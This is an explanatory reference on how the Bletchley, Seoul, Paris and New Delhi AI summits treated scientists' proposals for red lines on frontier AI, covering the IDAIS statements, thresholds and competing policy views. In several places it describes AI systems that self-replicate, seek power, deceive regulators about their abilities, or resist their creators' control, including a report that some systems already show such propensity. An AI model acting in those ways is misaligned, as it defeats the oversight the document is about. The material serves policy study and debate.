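# How the AI Summits from Bletchley to New Delhi Treated Scientists' Proposals for Red Lines

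## The four summits and the scientists' red lines

The AI summits are international meetings where governments, technology companies and researchers discuss the risks and uses of artificial intelligence. Four took place between November 2023 and February 2026, at Bletchley Park in England, in Seoul, in Paris and in New Delhi. Over the same years, a group of leading AI scientists from China and the West asked governments to adopt red lines, which are limits that hold under all circumstances on what AI systems may do or what people may use them for. Their main concern was frontier AI, the general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of their time. The group published one statement in the months or days before each summit, and a fifth after the New Delhi meeting.

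| Summit | Date | Host | Scientists' statement before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park | November 2023 | United Kingdom | Oxford, October 2023 |
| AI Seoul Summit | May 2024 | South Korea, with the United Kingdom | Beijing, March 2024 |
| AI Action Summit, Paris | February 2025 | France, with India as co-chair | Venice, September 2024 |
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi | February 2026 | India | Shanghai, July 2025 |

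### A series without a treaty

The summits have no founding treaty, charter, fixed membership or permanent secretariat. Each host government leads the drafting and picks the theme, so the summits' titles have changed from safety in Britain to action in France and impact in India. Each summit ends with one or more declarations, which are political statements. They place no duties on signatories under international law, and no court can enforce them.

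The summits have no secretariat, which is probably as much of a problem for anyone hoping to get a limit adopted as the lack of a treaty. Standing international bodies routinely carry unfinished business from one meeting to the next. In this series, a promise made at one summit comes up again at the next only if the new host or an influential participant wants it to.

The countries at Bletchley commissioned a scientific review of general-purpose AI, which has continued under later summit hosts. Its chair is the Montreal computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who also helped to found the scientists' dialogues described below. According to the latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), 29 nations, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union each nominated a representative to an advisory panel, and more than 100 experts contributed and had full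 discretion over the content. The review gathers evidence but has no power to set limits, and no government has to act on it.

A good deal of discussion at the summits also takes place outside the government negotiations. Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026) summarises one such event, an hour-long session in New Delhi on 20 February 2026. Its organiser, AI Safety Connect, holds meetings for policymakers, companies and academics at the AI summits and around the UN General Assembly. A call for red lines at such an event is recorded, but no government has to respond to it.

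### Red lines and thresholds

Much of the argument about the summits depends on the difference between a red line and a threshold. A threshold is a level of capability or risk, set in advance, at which somebody must respond in a specified way. For example, a red line on biological weapons would prohibit any AI system from helping anyone build one, while a threshold would require a developer to add specific safeguards if its model reached a certain score on a test of biological skill.

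Suppose, hypothetically, that the test runs from 0 to 100 and the threshold is 60. If a new model scores 72, the developer can add filters that block dangerous questions, check the identity of users who want fuller access, and release the model without breaking the rule. It may also release next year's model, which scores 85, with heavier safeguards, unless there is a further threshold at which the developer must stop.

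The red line prohibits anyone from releasing a system that would in fact help someone build the weapon, however useful the system is for medicine and however many safeguards its developer has already tried. The score is only evidence of whether the system would help. A developer can cite safeguards only as a reason to believe that the system does not cross the line.

In practice the two instruments overlap, because nobody can test a model against a prohibition alone. Even a chemistry textbook helps a weapon-maker a little, so someone has to decide how much help is too much and how to measure it. The World Economic Forum (2025) acknowledges this difficulty for red lines in general. Even a familiar limit such as a ban on discrimination is hard to define because countries protect different groups, and much work remains on which lines to choose, how to define them and whether developers can comply.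 Its paper describes how a regulator might check compliance before release through registration, licensing or certification. Certification could include a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use.

So a red line needs thresholds to work, but a company or a government can set thresholds without a red line. Whoever chooses the thresholds then also decides, in effect, where the limit lies and when to move it.

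### The first two statements

The scientists' statements come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, or IDAIS, a series of meetings that began in October 2023. Its four conveners were Bengio and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, together with Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a Tsinghua professor and former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. They met first at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. (Bletchley Park, where the governments gathered shortly afterwards, is a different place.)

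The organisers published the result on 31 October 2023, the eve of the Bletchley summit. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), a press release from Russell's research group at Berkeley, contains the full text and the names of nineteen signatories. They asked governments to define "clear red lines" that, if crossed, would lead to the immediate termination of the system and every copy of it. Governments would work together to build and maintain the capacity to do this. Developers of the most advanced models would have to satisfy regulators, both during training and before release, that their systems would not cross the lines. If developers failed to do so, Russell said, "they cannot build or deploy their systems."

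The signatories also proposed more ordinary regulatory tools. They wanted mandatory registration of models above a certain capability threshold, including open-source copies and derivatives, and independent audits of frontier developers. Governments were to monitor large data centres and track AI incidents. Developers were to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, and government agencies were to fund academic and non-profit work on AI safety and governance in at least the same proportion. The Oxford statement gave the governments arriving at Bletchley a proposal for red lines as a type of rule, with a penalty and a burden of proof, but it did not list what the rule would forbid.

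The list came four and a half months later. Scientists met in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, now joined by Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, and IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets out five limits, which its signatories described as a non-exhaustive start:

- Autonomous replication or improvement: a system must not have the ability to copy itself or make itself better unless humans explicitly approve and take part. Building a new system of similar or greater ability counts as well.
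- Power seeking: a system must not act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
- Assisting weapon development: a system must not substantially add to anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, and must not violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
- Cyberattacks: a system must not have the ability to carry out, on its own, attacks that cause serious financial losses or comparable harm.
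- Deception: a system must not have the ability to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it can cross, or is likely to cross, any of the other four lines.

The red lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception forbid an ability, so a model that could carry out a ruinous cyberattack unaided has already crossed the line even if nobody asks it to. The line on power seeking forbids conduct, and the weapons line mostly concerns what a system does for its users. The deception line also matters for enforcing the other four, because a regulator who relies on tests learns nothing from a model that can hide its abilities.

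Several of the limits also depend on words such as "unduly", "substantially", "serious" and "consistently", which nobody can enforce until someone defines how to measure them. The signatories knew this, and asked for methods of applying the lines to be developed before there was any meaningful risk of a system crossing them. A sceptic could fairly reply that they had left the hardest part of the work undone, though a two-day meeting of scientists was never going to settle what a regulator should count as "substantial" help with a nerve agent. The statement assigns that work to institutions that did not yet exist.

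The Beijing statement proposes enforcing the red lines in steps. Each country would immediately start registering AI models and training runs above set levels of computing power or capability, so that its government could see the most advanced systems on its territory and have ways to stop dangerous ones from spreading. National regulators would then adopt globally aligned requirements to prevent anyone from crossing the lines. An international audit would check whether each country's regulations met the common standard, and access to global markets would depend on the result, giving every government a commercial reason to police its own developers.

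As at Oxford, IDAIS put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to demonstrate convincingly that their systems would not cross a line, by rigorous testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proof. It again demanded that both developers and government funders devote a third of research spending to safety. It replaced automatic termination with the more general "levers to stem distribution and operation of dangerous models", which leaves open what a government must do when a system crosses a line.

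On the second day, the scientists took their proposal to senior Chinese officials and company heads. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) reports that the officials "expressed enthusiasm" about it. This is the hosts' account of their own meeting, published by FAR.AI, the research organisation that then housed the dialogues' organisers, and it mentions no specific officials or commitments. The signatures are firmer evidence of the proposal's reach, as the Beijing signatories listed on the organisers' web page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, include the chief executive of the Chinese AI developer Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance, which owns TikTok.

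### What changed in Venice, Shanghai and London

Two summits had taken place by September 2024, when the dialogues met in Venice. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) praises both as promising first steps, mainly because they led states to set up AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models. Its signatories also told states that they "must go further than they do today".

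The signatories kept the Beijing red lines by name. Their main addition was a set of early-warning thresholds, which are levels of capability that indicate a model may cross a red line or come close to crossing one. A model below the thresholds would need only limited testing. For a model above them, the developer would have to submit a safety case, which IDAIS defined strictly, as a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community. States could also require independent experts to approve the case before the developer trained the model further or deployed it. The signatories presented this as a way to build on companies' existing voluntary policies and make them consistent with one another. In the biological example, the score of 60 would remain, but as a warning that a model is close to the red line.

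At Venice, the scientists also introduced the idea that states might check on one another. They called for an international body to bring national AI safety authorities together, and for research into ways of verifying claims about AI systems, from audits to mechanisms built into chips. In the version of the recommendations that Gardels published in the magazine Noema, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, the target for the proposed research funds is a third of AI research and development. The archived statement gives the target only as "a significant fraction".

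The Shanghai meeting of July 2025 dealt with deception and loss of control. Its participants called for "Global Verifiable Red Lines", actions that an AI system must never take, and for an international body to coordinate standards and verification. They also wanted developers to be required to give safety assurances, and urged research into systems that are safe by design. *Special Edition*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise whose chief executive signed the statement, finds much of the content familiar from earlier rounds. According to the newsletter, however, earlier statements had placed the dangers largely in the future, whereas the Shanghai signatories wrote that some existing systems already showed both the capability and the propensity to undermine their creators' efforts to control them.

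The fifth statement came from a meeting in London on 17 to 19 April 2026, two months after the New Delhi summit, so none of the four summits could have acted on it. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) describes the statement's subject as the spread of AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse. The signatories warned that within a year, people with minimal technical capacity would gain some of the cyberattack capabilities of states. The full English text, which appears in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), a notice from Zhang's institute, does not use the term "red line".

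The London signatories instead wanted governments and developers to jointly set legally binding thresholds for cyber capability. A model that reached a threshold would have to undergo testing before deployment and wait longer for release. The delay, which need not be permanent, would give defenders time to repair weaknesses. It would matter most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and which cannot be recalled afterwards. The scientists wanted these measures "codified through a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". For biology, they proposed graded oversight modelled on laboratory safety levels, with early access for the authorities, so that developers would not make the most important judgements alone.

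The London text gives some support to reading it as a retreat from red lines, but its subject was narrower than Beijing's. The signatories were writing about people who misuse AI in two fields, and they mentioned loss of control only as a future risk. AI systems had also crossed, or nearly crossed, one of the Beijing lines. According to Tsinghua AIR, some frontier systems could already execute offensive operations that used to take specialists weeks, which is close to what the Beijing line on cyberattacks forbids. Once systems have an ability, a rule about testing and delay offers more guidance on what to do next than a rule that no system may have it.

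### Levels of uptake

The level of uptake is a scale devised for this reference to compare what four quite different summits did with the scientists' proposals. Neither the scientists nor the governments use it, and someone else might reasonably divide it differently. It has six levels, ordered from lowest to highest.

1. Absent: the proposal left no trace in the summit's sessions or texts.
2. Voiced in a session: someone argued for it at the summit. In Seoul, for example, Brian Tse, the chief executive of Concordia AI, spoke of "an urgent need to broker consensus around international AI safety red lines".
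3. Recorded by the chair: the host wrote the point into its own summary of the discussion, which commits no other government.
4. Named as a risk in an agreed text: governments jointly acknowledged the danger that the red line addresses, and set no limit.
5. Promised further work by a date: governments undertook to develop a limit or a threshold and gave a deadline, so that anyone can check later whether they met it.
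6. Agreed as a limit: governments jointly declared that no AI system may do the thing in question.

In the biological example, a text at the fourth level would mention that AI might help people make biological weapons. At the fifth level, governments would promise to decide by the next summit how much help is too much. They would rule out the help only at the sixth level.

Each proposal is rated separately, by the highest level it reached at a given summit. Parts of a proposal can therefore receive different levels. For example, governments may name weapons as a risk in a text that omits registration, market access and the burden of proof on developers. Only what governments endorsed counts, so a company's pledge to set its own thresholds does not raise a proposal's level. Even a limit at the sixth level would not be legally binding if it appeared in a summit declaration.

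## Four views of how the summits treated red lines

People who followed the summits closely disagree about what happened to the scientists' proposals and what to try next. Some think governments were taking up the proposals until France changed the agenda. Others think that companies should set the limits while the science is young, that talk of extreme risk held back the countries that most need AI, or that a summit was never the right place to agree on a limit. These views overlap. Bengio has welcomed company pledges and called for regulation in the same statement, and someone can regret what happened in Paris without wanting another summit.

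### The summits were receptive and can be again

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, an appeal to governments by 25 researchers, including Hinton and all four conveners of the scientists' dialogues, appeared in *Science* on 20 May 2024, the day before the Seoul summit opened. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) had circulated a first version before Bletchley. They credited governments with promising first steps but thought existing plans fell far short of what rapid progress would demand.

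"Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress" centrally proposes policies that take effect automatically when AI reaches set capability milestones. Requirements become strict if AI advances quickly and relax if it slows down. This makes it easier for governments to reach agreement at a summit when they disagree about how fast AI will improve. A government that expects progress to stall can readily accept such a rule, because it expects the strict requirements never to apply.

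The rest of the plan is similar to the Beijing red lines. Developers would have to submit safety cases showing, among other things, that their systems will not cross certain red lines. Governments would set the risk thresholds, employ experts to assess the cases, and hold developers liable if their claims proved false. Governments would also need the power to license and halt the development of exceptionally capable systems.

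Bengio and colleagues acknowledged that the available tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot reliably show that it lacks one. Decisions that depend on a model not crossing a red line therefore need large safety margins. Suppose that a model becomes a real help to weapon-makers at a score of 80 on the hypothetical biology test, and that testers may underestimate its ability by up to 20 points. The threshold would then have to be 60, though regulators could raise it if better tests reduced the possible error.

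The authors clearly saw the summits as a place to win these commitments. In the University of Oxford's press release for the paper, *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*, the Oxford engineer Philip Torr said that the previous summit had agreed on the need for action and that "it is time to go from vague proposals to concrete commitments". Russell wanted strict regulation by governments, "not voluntary codes of conduct written by industry", and complained that sandwich shops face more regulations than AI companies do. The release also compares the US AI Safety Institute's budget of $10 million a year with the US Food and Drug Administration's $6.7 billion.

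Two days later, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union ended the Seoul summit by promising to develop shared thresholds for severe risks. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, countries had never agreed to do this before. The risks included help with chemical or biological weapons, and systems that evade human oversight through deception or autonomous replication. Weapons, deception and autonomous replication were all on the list the scientists drew up in Beijing ten weeks earlier.

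Sixteen companies had also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments the day before, voluntarily pledging to set and publish their own thresholds and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model at all. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* collects the reactions. Bengio called the pledges "an important step forward in establishing an international governance regime" and added that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany them. Beth Barnes, founder of METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, thought international agreement on red lines was vital and was excited that so many parties had agreed to set some out.

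On this view, the Paris summit interrupted a process that was working. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, was hopeful beforehand. In *Experts warn of AI loss of control, urge regulation*, an AFP report carried by The News International, he called France "a wonderful champion of international collaboration" and said it had the opportunity to lead the rest of the world. At the summit, he told The Guardian in *'Engine of inequality'* that the promising work done at Bletchley had been partly undone.

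Others were just as disappointed. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, reports that Tegmark's institute urged countries not to sign the final declaration, and that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, spoke of a "missed opportunity". Bengio said in Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025) that world leaders needed to take the risks much more seriously and that "the summit missed this opportunity".

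People who call the summit a missed opportunity believe it could have taken that opportunity. They attribute the outcome to the host's choice of agenda and do not accept that governments had considered the scientists' limits and rejected them. Since each host picks its own theme, a later one can pick safety again. The right people also kept coming. Rebecca Finlay, who runs Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies and civil society together, told Axios in Paris that important discussions about safety were taking place there even if the official actions brought no tangible progress.

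### Companies should set the thresholds for now

The first argument for leaving thresholds to companies is that people knew too little about AI. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, spoke at the Royal Society in London a week before Bletchley. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) said that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", and asked how anyone could write sensible laws "for something we don't yet fully understand". His reluctance was also partly a matter of principle, because his government had a presumption in favour of innovation.

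Sunak said that nobody should rely on AI developers "marking their own homework", and that only governments could properly assess risks to national security. Britain would build its own capacity to test models. It had already invested £100 million in a taskforce, and a new AI Safety Institute would examine each new type of AI. Companies had given the government privileged access to their models, which it might not have obtained if it had rushed to legislate. The government would learn how to measure the risks before considering binding rules.

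At Seoul, the British and Korean governments turned this into a division of labour. Michelle Donelan, Britain's technology secretary, said that companies would establish "thresholds of risk beyond which they won't release their models", while countries would work together on the thresholds at which risks become severe. Each company would publish a safety framework stating how it measures its models' risks, which risks it considers intolerable, and what it will do to stay below its thresholds. The company would take input from trusted actors, including its home government where appropriate.

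Lee Jong-Ho, the Korean science minister, argued that no country or company could ensure AI safety alone, and expected the pledges to become best practice across the industry. The signatories included Zhipu AI from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, as well as the large American developers. No single country's law could easily have covered all of them, and a treaty would probably have taken years to negotiate.

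A pledge is also easier to revise than a statute. Gillian Hadfield, a Toronto professor who had signed the Science paper, praised the commitments for "offering flexibility to allow for change as the landscape evolves". Anna Makanju of OpenAI liked their emphasis on refining methods as the science develops.

The technical side of the argument comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers. Its *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* compares several ways of defining a threshold, and the comparison helps explain why a government might hesitate to write one into law.

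A compute threshold is a fixed amount of computation used to train a model. Compute is easy to measure, and models trained with more of it have tended to be more capable. But better algorithms now let developers build high-risk systems with less compute than expected. A fixed threshold can therefore miss a small, dangerous model and leave evaluators with too many large, harmless ones to check. The Forum considers compute useful at best as an initial filter.

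A risk threshold limits the likelihood and size of a harm. For example, a rule might forbid a model from adding more than a one-in-a-million chance per year of an attack that kills a thousand people. This kind of threshold comes closest to what the public cares about. Aviation regulators do something similar when they set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour, but they have long records of flights and a good understanding of how aircraft fail. Frontier AI has no comparable record, and the systems may fail in ways nobody has seen. Choosing the number also means trading benefits against lives, and the Forum thinks a multilateral discussion should come first.

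The remaining kind is the capability threshold, such as the score of 60 on the biology test. Capability thresholds predict eventual harm less well, because much depends on how people use the model, but they can be measured today. They have become the most common kind in company frameworks. Some developers instead start from an outcome they consider intolerable and test whether their model could uniquely enable a scenario that leads to it. In either case, the developer has access to the model throughout training and can test it before any outsider sees it.

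Developers may also agree on thresholds without a law. In the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), member companies and biosafety specialists describe an emerging industry consensus on one core threshold for biological risk. In its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), the Forum expects the frameworks to change as capabilities advance, and it leaves it to inclusive public discussion to decide which trade-offs between risk and benefit are acceptable.

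The scientists who wanted red lines provide some of the best support for seeing delegation as a stopgap. Bengio and colleagues asked major companies to promptly publish "if-then" commitments, stating which safety measures they would take if their systems proved to have specific red-line capabilities. Outsiders would scrutinise the commitments, and regulators would use the best of them to inform standards for every company. The scientists also worried about "quickly outdated, inflexible laws", though their remedy was expert public institutions with the authority to act fast. On this view, the company thresholds are an early version of regulation. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to Elon Musk's company xAI, said at Seoul that the commitments help to lay the foundation for concrete domestic regulation.

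### Opportunity and access should come first

Anne Bouverot, President Emmanuel Macron's special envoy for AI, led the preparations for the Paris summit. Almost seven months before it, she was interviewed for *Episode 25* (2024) of the Washington AI Network's podcast. She said the earlier summits had done a great job of agreeing voluntary commitments, but governments could not keep adding to them forever and had to "move to concrete actions". She said France had dropped "safety" from the summit's title partly because the word tends to focus attention on risks and so "prevent people from being on the front foot".

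Bouverot's priority was what she called public interest AI. She wanted to be able to tell people in Africa, Latin America, South-East Asia and parts of Europe that they could take part too, with help getting computing power, data and practical training. She said she heard this demand clearly wherever she travelled. She thought a summit about frontier models and red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, would mean little to most citizens. They would want to know what AI could do for cancer detection, schools or the climate.

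Bouverot approached risk by looking at how AI is used. She argued that chatbots are not critical systems, because a user who cannot get an answer is annoyed but does not miss a flight. When an airline builds the same model into its operations, she said, the aviation industry should apply specific procedures, as it has for other innovations. She also agreed with her interviewer that nobody checks whether companies keep voluntary commitments, and she proposed technical standards, with companies publishing how well they meet them. This is a coherent alternative to red lines on what models can do, because it applies controls to the uses where people might get hurt.

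People who hold this view generally regard the extreme risks as unproven. Shortly before the summit, Bouverot said that there was no evidence so far that an AI system could escape human control. *5 Notes from the Big Paris A.I. Summit* (2025) reports that she criticised "exaggerated fears" in her opening remarks in Paris. *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*, a commentary in Tech Policy Press, extends the criticism to the earlier summits. It argues that when campaigners and scientists warned publicly of human extinction in 2023, policymakers were embarrassed to endorse what looked like science fiction and afraid to dismiss it, so they adopted "AI safety" as a conveniently flexible term. If so, the language agreed at Bletchley and Seoul did not reflect a considered judgement that AI needed limits.

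On 11 February 2025, the American vice-president, JD Vance, made an economic case against restricting AI. He said in *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (Vance, 2025) that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He argued that restricting AI's development now would "unfairly benefit incumbents in this space" and paralyse one of the most promising technologies in generations, and that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". His example was the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which he said leaves smaller firms to choose between endless compliance costs and the risk of massive fines, and leads some to block European users altogether.

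The same reasoning applies to red lines that put the burden of proof on developers. A company with thousands of engineers can afford to write a quantitative safety case for each model, but a start-up may not be able to, even if its model is no more dangerous. In a passage quoted by eTrade for all, a UN-led partnership on digital trade and development, Vance said that when "a massive incumbent" asks for safety regulations, governments should ask whether the public or the incumbent stands to benefit.

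The French government's advisers had voiced a similar suspicion. Pouget (2024), in *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI*, describes the report of the national AI commission, which Bouverot had co-chaired. The commission largely treated the gravest risks as hype and suggested that they served to justify barriers to entry, which would concentrate AI among the companies that already dominate it. It worried more about concentrated power, disrupted jobs and the loss of languages and cultures. It also criticized an American order requiring providers of computing infrastructure to report foreigners who trained powerful models, which it saw as a way to slow foreign competitors.

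Many governments in poorer countries worry most about being left out. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, co-chaired the Paris summit. *India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit*, from IDSA, a defence and security think tank in New Delhi, reports that he called there for governance that encourages innovation as well as managing risk, and for equitable access, particularly for the Global South. It also reports that people speak more than 7,100 languages but AI works well in only a few of them, and that only 10 per cent of the grants for AI projects addressing the UN's development goals went to organisations based in low- or middle-income countries.

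IDSA also objects directly to thresholds. It argues that rich countries could use "safe" and "responsible" AI as a cover for denying technology to others, with "discretionary thresholds that define 'unsafe' AI to gatekeep technologies", and that strict binding rules would hold back innovation in the Global South and preserve developed countries' advantages. The think tank would accept closer scrutiny of high-risk uses such as surveillance, but wants lighter obligations for fields like farming advice and neglected diseases. Otherwise, countries without a frontier developer would have to accept limits designed around other countries' companies.

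eTrade for all considers the Paris summit a success because it moved the discussion from speculative long-term dangers to jobs, innovation and the public good. The Journal, an American newspaper, quotes Vance making the point more bluntly: "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety."

### Summits are the wrong place for limits

Some of the people most worried about extreme risks have given up on the summits as a way to deal with them. One is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who attended the Paris summit. In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the London defence think tank RUSI, he admits that he had underestimated how fast political priorities were changing. The safety community had wrongly expected even a host with other priorities to respect the process begun at Bletchley. Participating organisations presented company safety frameworks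 at hastily arranged events in hotels around Paris, while the organisers relegated discussion of the new international scientific report to a back room.

With India due to host next, Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that it would be tempting but mistaken to steer the series back towards Bletchley's goals, or to find room for extreme risks alongside economic growth, diversity and present-day harms. He thought the communities that care about each subject would end up in conflict, and could hope for a watered-down text on all of them at best.

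He wanted separate channels for safety and security, with technical and security experts closely involved. The work would start with Britain and the United States, which had the strongest government testing institutes and most of the leading companies, and could later extend to allies through the network of AI safety institutes. A country on good terms with both China and the West, such as Singapore, might act as an intermediary. Narrowing the subject would also make it easier to win American support, since rules for a few of the most advanced models need not burden the rest of the economy.

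China, the United States and Britain also share an interest in preventing criminal or terrorist groups from taking over powerful models, because each country has far more computer systems to protect than any such group. They might begin cooperating against that danger while still competing elsewhere. Ó hÉigeartaigh still wants governments to "agree on red lines to avoid catastrophic outcomes", but he objects to the venue.

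The summits' growing size was one obstacle to agreement. According to CSIS, Britain capped Bletchley at 100 people representing 30 countries, while France invited more than 1,000 from over 100 countries. The larger gathering suited France, which wanted to attract investment and announced commitments of more than €109 billion, but it made consensus much harder to reach. By February 2026, Indian officials were expecting a quarter of a million people in New Delhi.

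*Do AI summits work?* (2026), which the London foreign-policy institute Chatham House published during the New Delhi summit, calls the event "too crowded a platform, with too many agendas". The institute describes it as a monument to India's AI ambitions, meant to attract business and to present the country as an alternative partner to the United States and China. A host with those aims has little reason to start an argument about limits on AI that could end without agreement. Chatham House grants that useful conversations happen at summits, and that an imperfect summit may be better than none.

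The paper instead proposes working out solutions in small expert or regional meetings and bringing them to large gatherings only once they have been tried and people trust them. It describes scientist-led bodies as especially promising because they can make disputes less political and build trust in findings across geopolitical divides. It cites the international scientific report, the UN's planned scientific panel on AI, and civil society groups that were already bringing scientists and experts together to seek agreement on red lines for unacceptable risks such as bioterrorism. Consensus-building states, perhaps Singapore, Brazil or Switzerland, could then champion the results.

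Some officials would rather return to the UN and other standing bodies. After Paris, European government officials told CSIS they were considering asking for an end to the summits. They preferred to focus on existing commitments under the UN's Global Digital Compact, the UN scientific panel, and the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental forum outside the UN. These have members and mandates that outlast any one summit host.

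Chatham House is not especially hopeful about any venue. It thinks a global agreement has no chance without the United States and China, and warns that a serious AI crisis may come before effective international governance exists. This is another reason it favours small groups, which can prepare a response to a crisis without waiting for the next summit.

### Where the views part

The four views differ over values, especially how much weight to give an unproven risk of catastrophe against a benefit people could have now. They also include claims about what happened, which can be checked against the documents. Four questions matter most.

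1. Did governments take up the content of the scientists' proposals at Bletchley and Seoul? Anyone who hopes to revive the summits needs the answer to be yes. If "AI safety" was only a convenient phrase, the agreed texts should mention dangers without committing anyone to limits.
2. Did leaving the thresholds to companies work? Its defenders expected companies to publish thresholds, keep to them and move towards common standards. Even as a stopgap, the arrangement makes little sense if companies can loosen a threshold whenever it becomes inconvenient.
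3. Why did no government thresholds appear in Paris? If the French agenda was the reason, a different host could take up the work again. If governments had come to doubt the risks, or had never started on the thresholds they promised in Seoul, a sympathetic host would not be enough.
4. Could any summit of this kind agree a limit? Bletchley had a small guest list and a host that cared about extreme risks, so it offers a fairer test than Paris or New Delhi of whether the format itself is to blame.

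## Did governments take up the scientists' limits at Bletchley and Seoul?

Governments at Bletchley and Seoul acknowledged most of the dangers that the scientists wanted to rule out, but ruled out none. They went furthest in Seoul, where ministers planned to work on thresholds for some of those dangers before the Paris summit. People who regard the early summits as receptive rely heavily on that plan, so its exact wording matters.

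### The Bletchley Declaration

On 1 November 2023, the day after the scientists published their Oxford statement, the European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, agreed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They acknowledged that the most advanced models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm", through deliberate misuse or through problems of control, where systems do not do what people want. They were most concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and that AI might make disinformation worse.

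The countries promised much less about what they would do. They resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on the risks of frontier AI. They would build a shared scientific understanding, and each would develop its own policies, which could differ with national circumstances and laws. They said countries should consider a proportionate approach to regulation that favours innovation. They also said developers had a particularly strong responsibility for safety, and encouraged them to be open about how they measure and reduce dangerous capabilities. The text does not set a capability level at which anyone must act, forbid any use of AI, or require anyone to shut a system down.

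At Bletchley, governments jointly named cyberattacks, biological misuse and loss of control as risks but set no limits on them, which is the fourth level of uptake.

It would be unfair to treat this as a refusal of red lines. The scientists had met near Oxford earlier in October and may have shared their conclusions privately, but many governments approved the text the day after those conclusions were published, so it must have been almost finished by then. The scientists had also not yet said which limits they wanted, since the Beijing list came four months later. And the UK government, as host, had already given its own account of the dangers in its *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper* (2023), issued on 25 October as background for the talks.

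### Bolder ideas in the chair's record

Participants went further in discussion than their governments did in the Declaration. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) summarises the first day's eight roundtables, using points that officials discussed with each roundtable's chair. Britain published the summaries as host and added that they were not British policy. No other government had to approve them, so a proposal that appears only in these summaries is at the third level, recorded by the chair.

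Josephine Teo, then Singapore's minister for communications and information, chaired the roundtable on loss of control. Participants considered existing systems fairly easy to control, because they needed human prompting, generally failed at planning over time and could do little in the real world. They were unsure whether anyone could ever build a system that would substantially evade human control, and they lacked the evidence to rule out an existential threat from future systems. Given that uncertainty, they thought tighter restrictions on some aspects of frontier development, "or potentially even a pause", might be suitable so that people could enjoy existing AI while safety research continued. Any such measure would depend on whether governments could stop bad actors from getting around it.

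A pause is in one way more drastic than a red line, because it stops harmless work as well as dangerous work. But the participants raised it only as an option. They did not specify which work would stop, what would trigger the pause or how long it would last, and none of them had to say whether their government would adopt it.

Michelle Donelan, Britain's technology secretary, chaired the roundtable on what developers should do as their models become more capable. It concluded that company policies were "just the baseline" and did not remove the need for government standards and regulation. It also concluded that companies had to improve their policies within months, and that trusted outside bodies such as the new British and American AI safety institutes would have to supply standard tests. Six months later in Seoul, Donelan presented the company commitments, though her roundtable had found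 such policies insufficient on their own.

The summaries also contain proposals on proof and shutdown similar to the scientists'. The roundtable led by Angela McLean, the British government's chief scientific adviser, wanted AI vendors to keep the burden of proving their systems safe and scientists to design the tests. It also wanted "non-removable off switches". The Oxford signatories had asked for stronger measures, with regulators judging the proof and compulsory shutdown for any system that crossed a red line.

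Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, whom the Center for Human-Compatible AI lists among the Oxford signatories, chaired the roundtable on unpredictable advances in capability. Participants agreed that the promise of benefits was no reason to skip or rush safety testing, and worried that nobody can withdraw an open model after its release. Their summary does not mention red lines. The omission suggests that having a sympathetic scientist as chair was not enough to get red lines included. It is not evidence about Zeng's own views, since a chair is supposed to report what the participants think.

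The closest match to the Oxford proposals is in the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). It lists eight "more ambitious policies", which participants agreed to discuss again at the summits in South Korea and France. Multiple participants thought that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal or regulatory footing. The summary also includes a suggestion that governments might sometimes presume a model dangerous until its developer proved it safe. They could apply this rule to the models of the day, or only to models above certain capability thresholds, which would act as "gates" before deployment.

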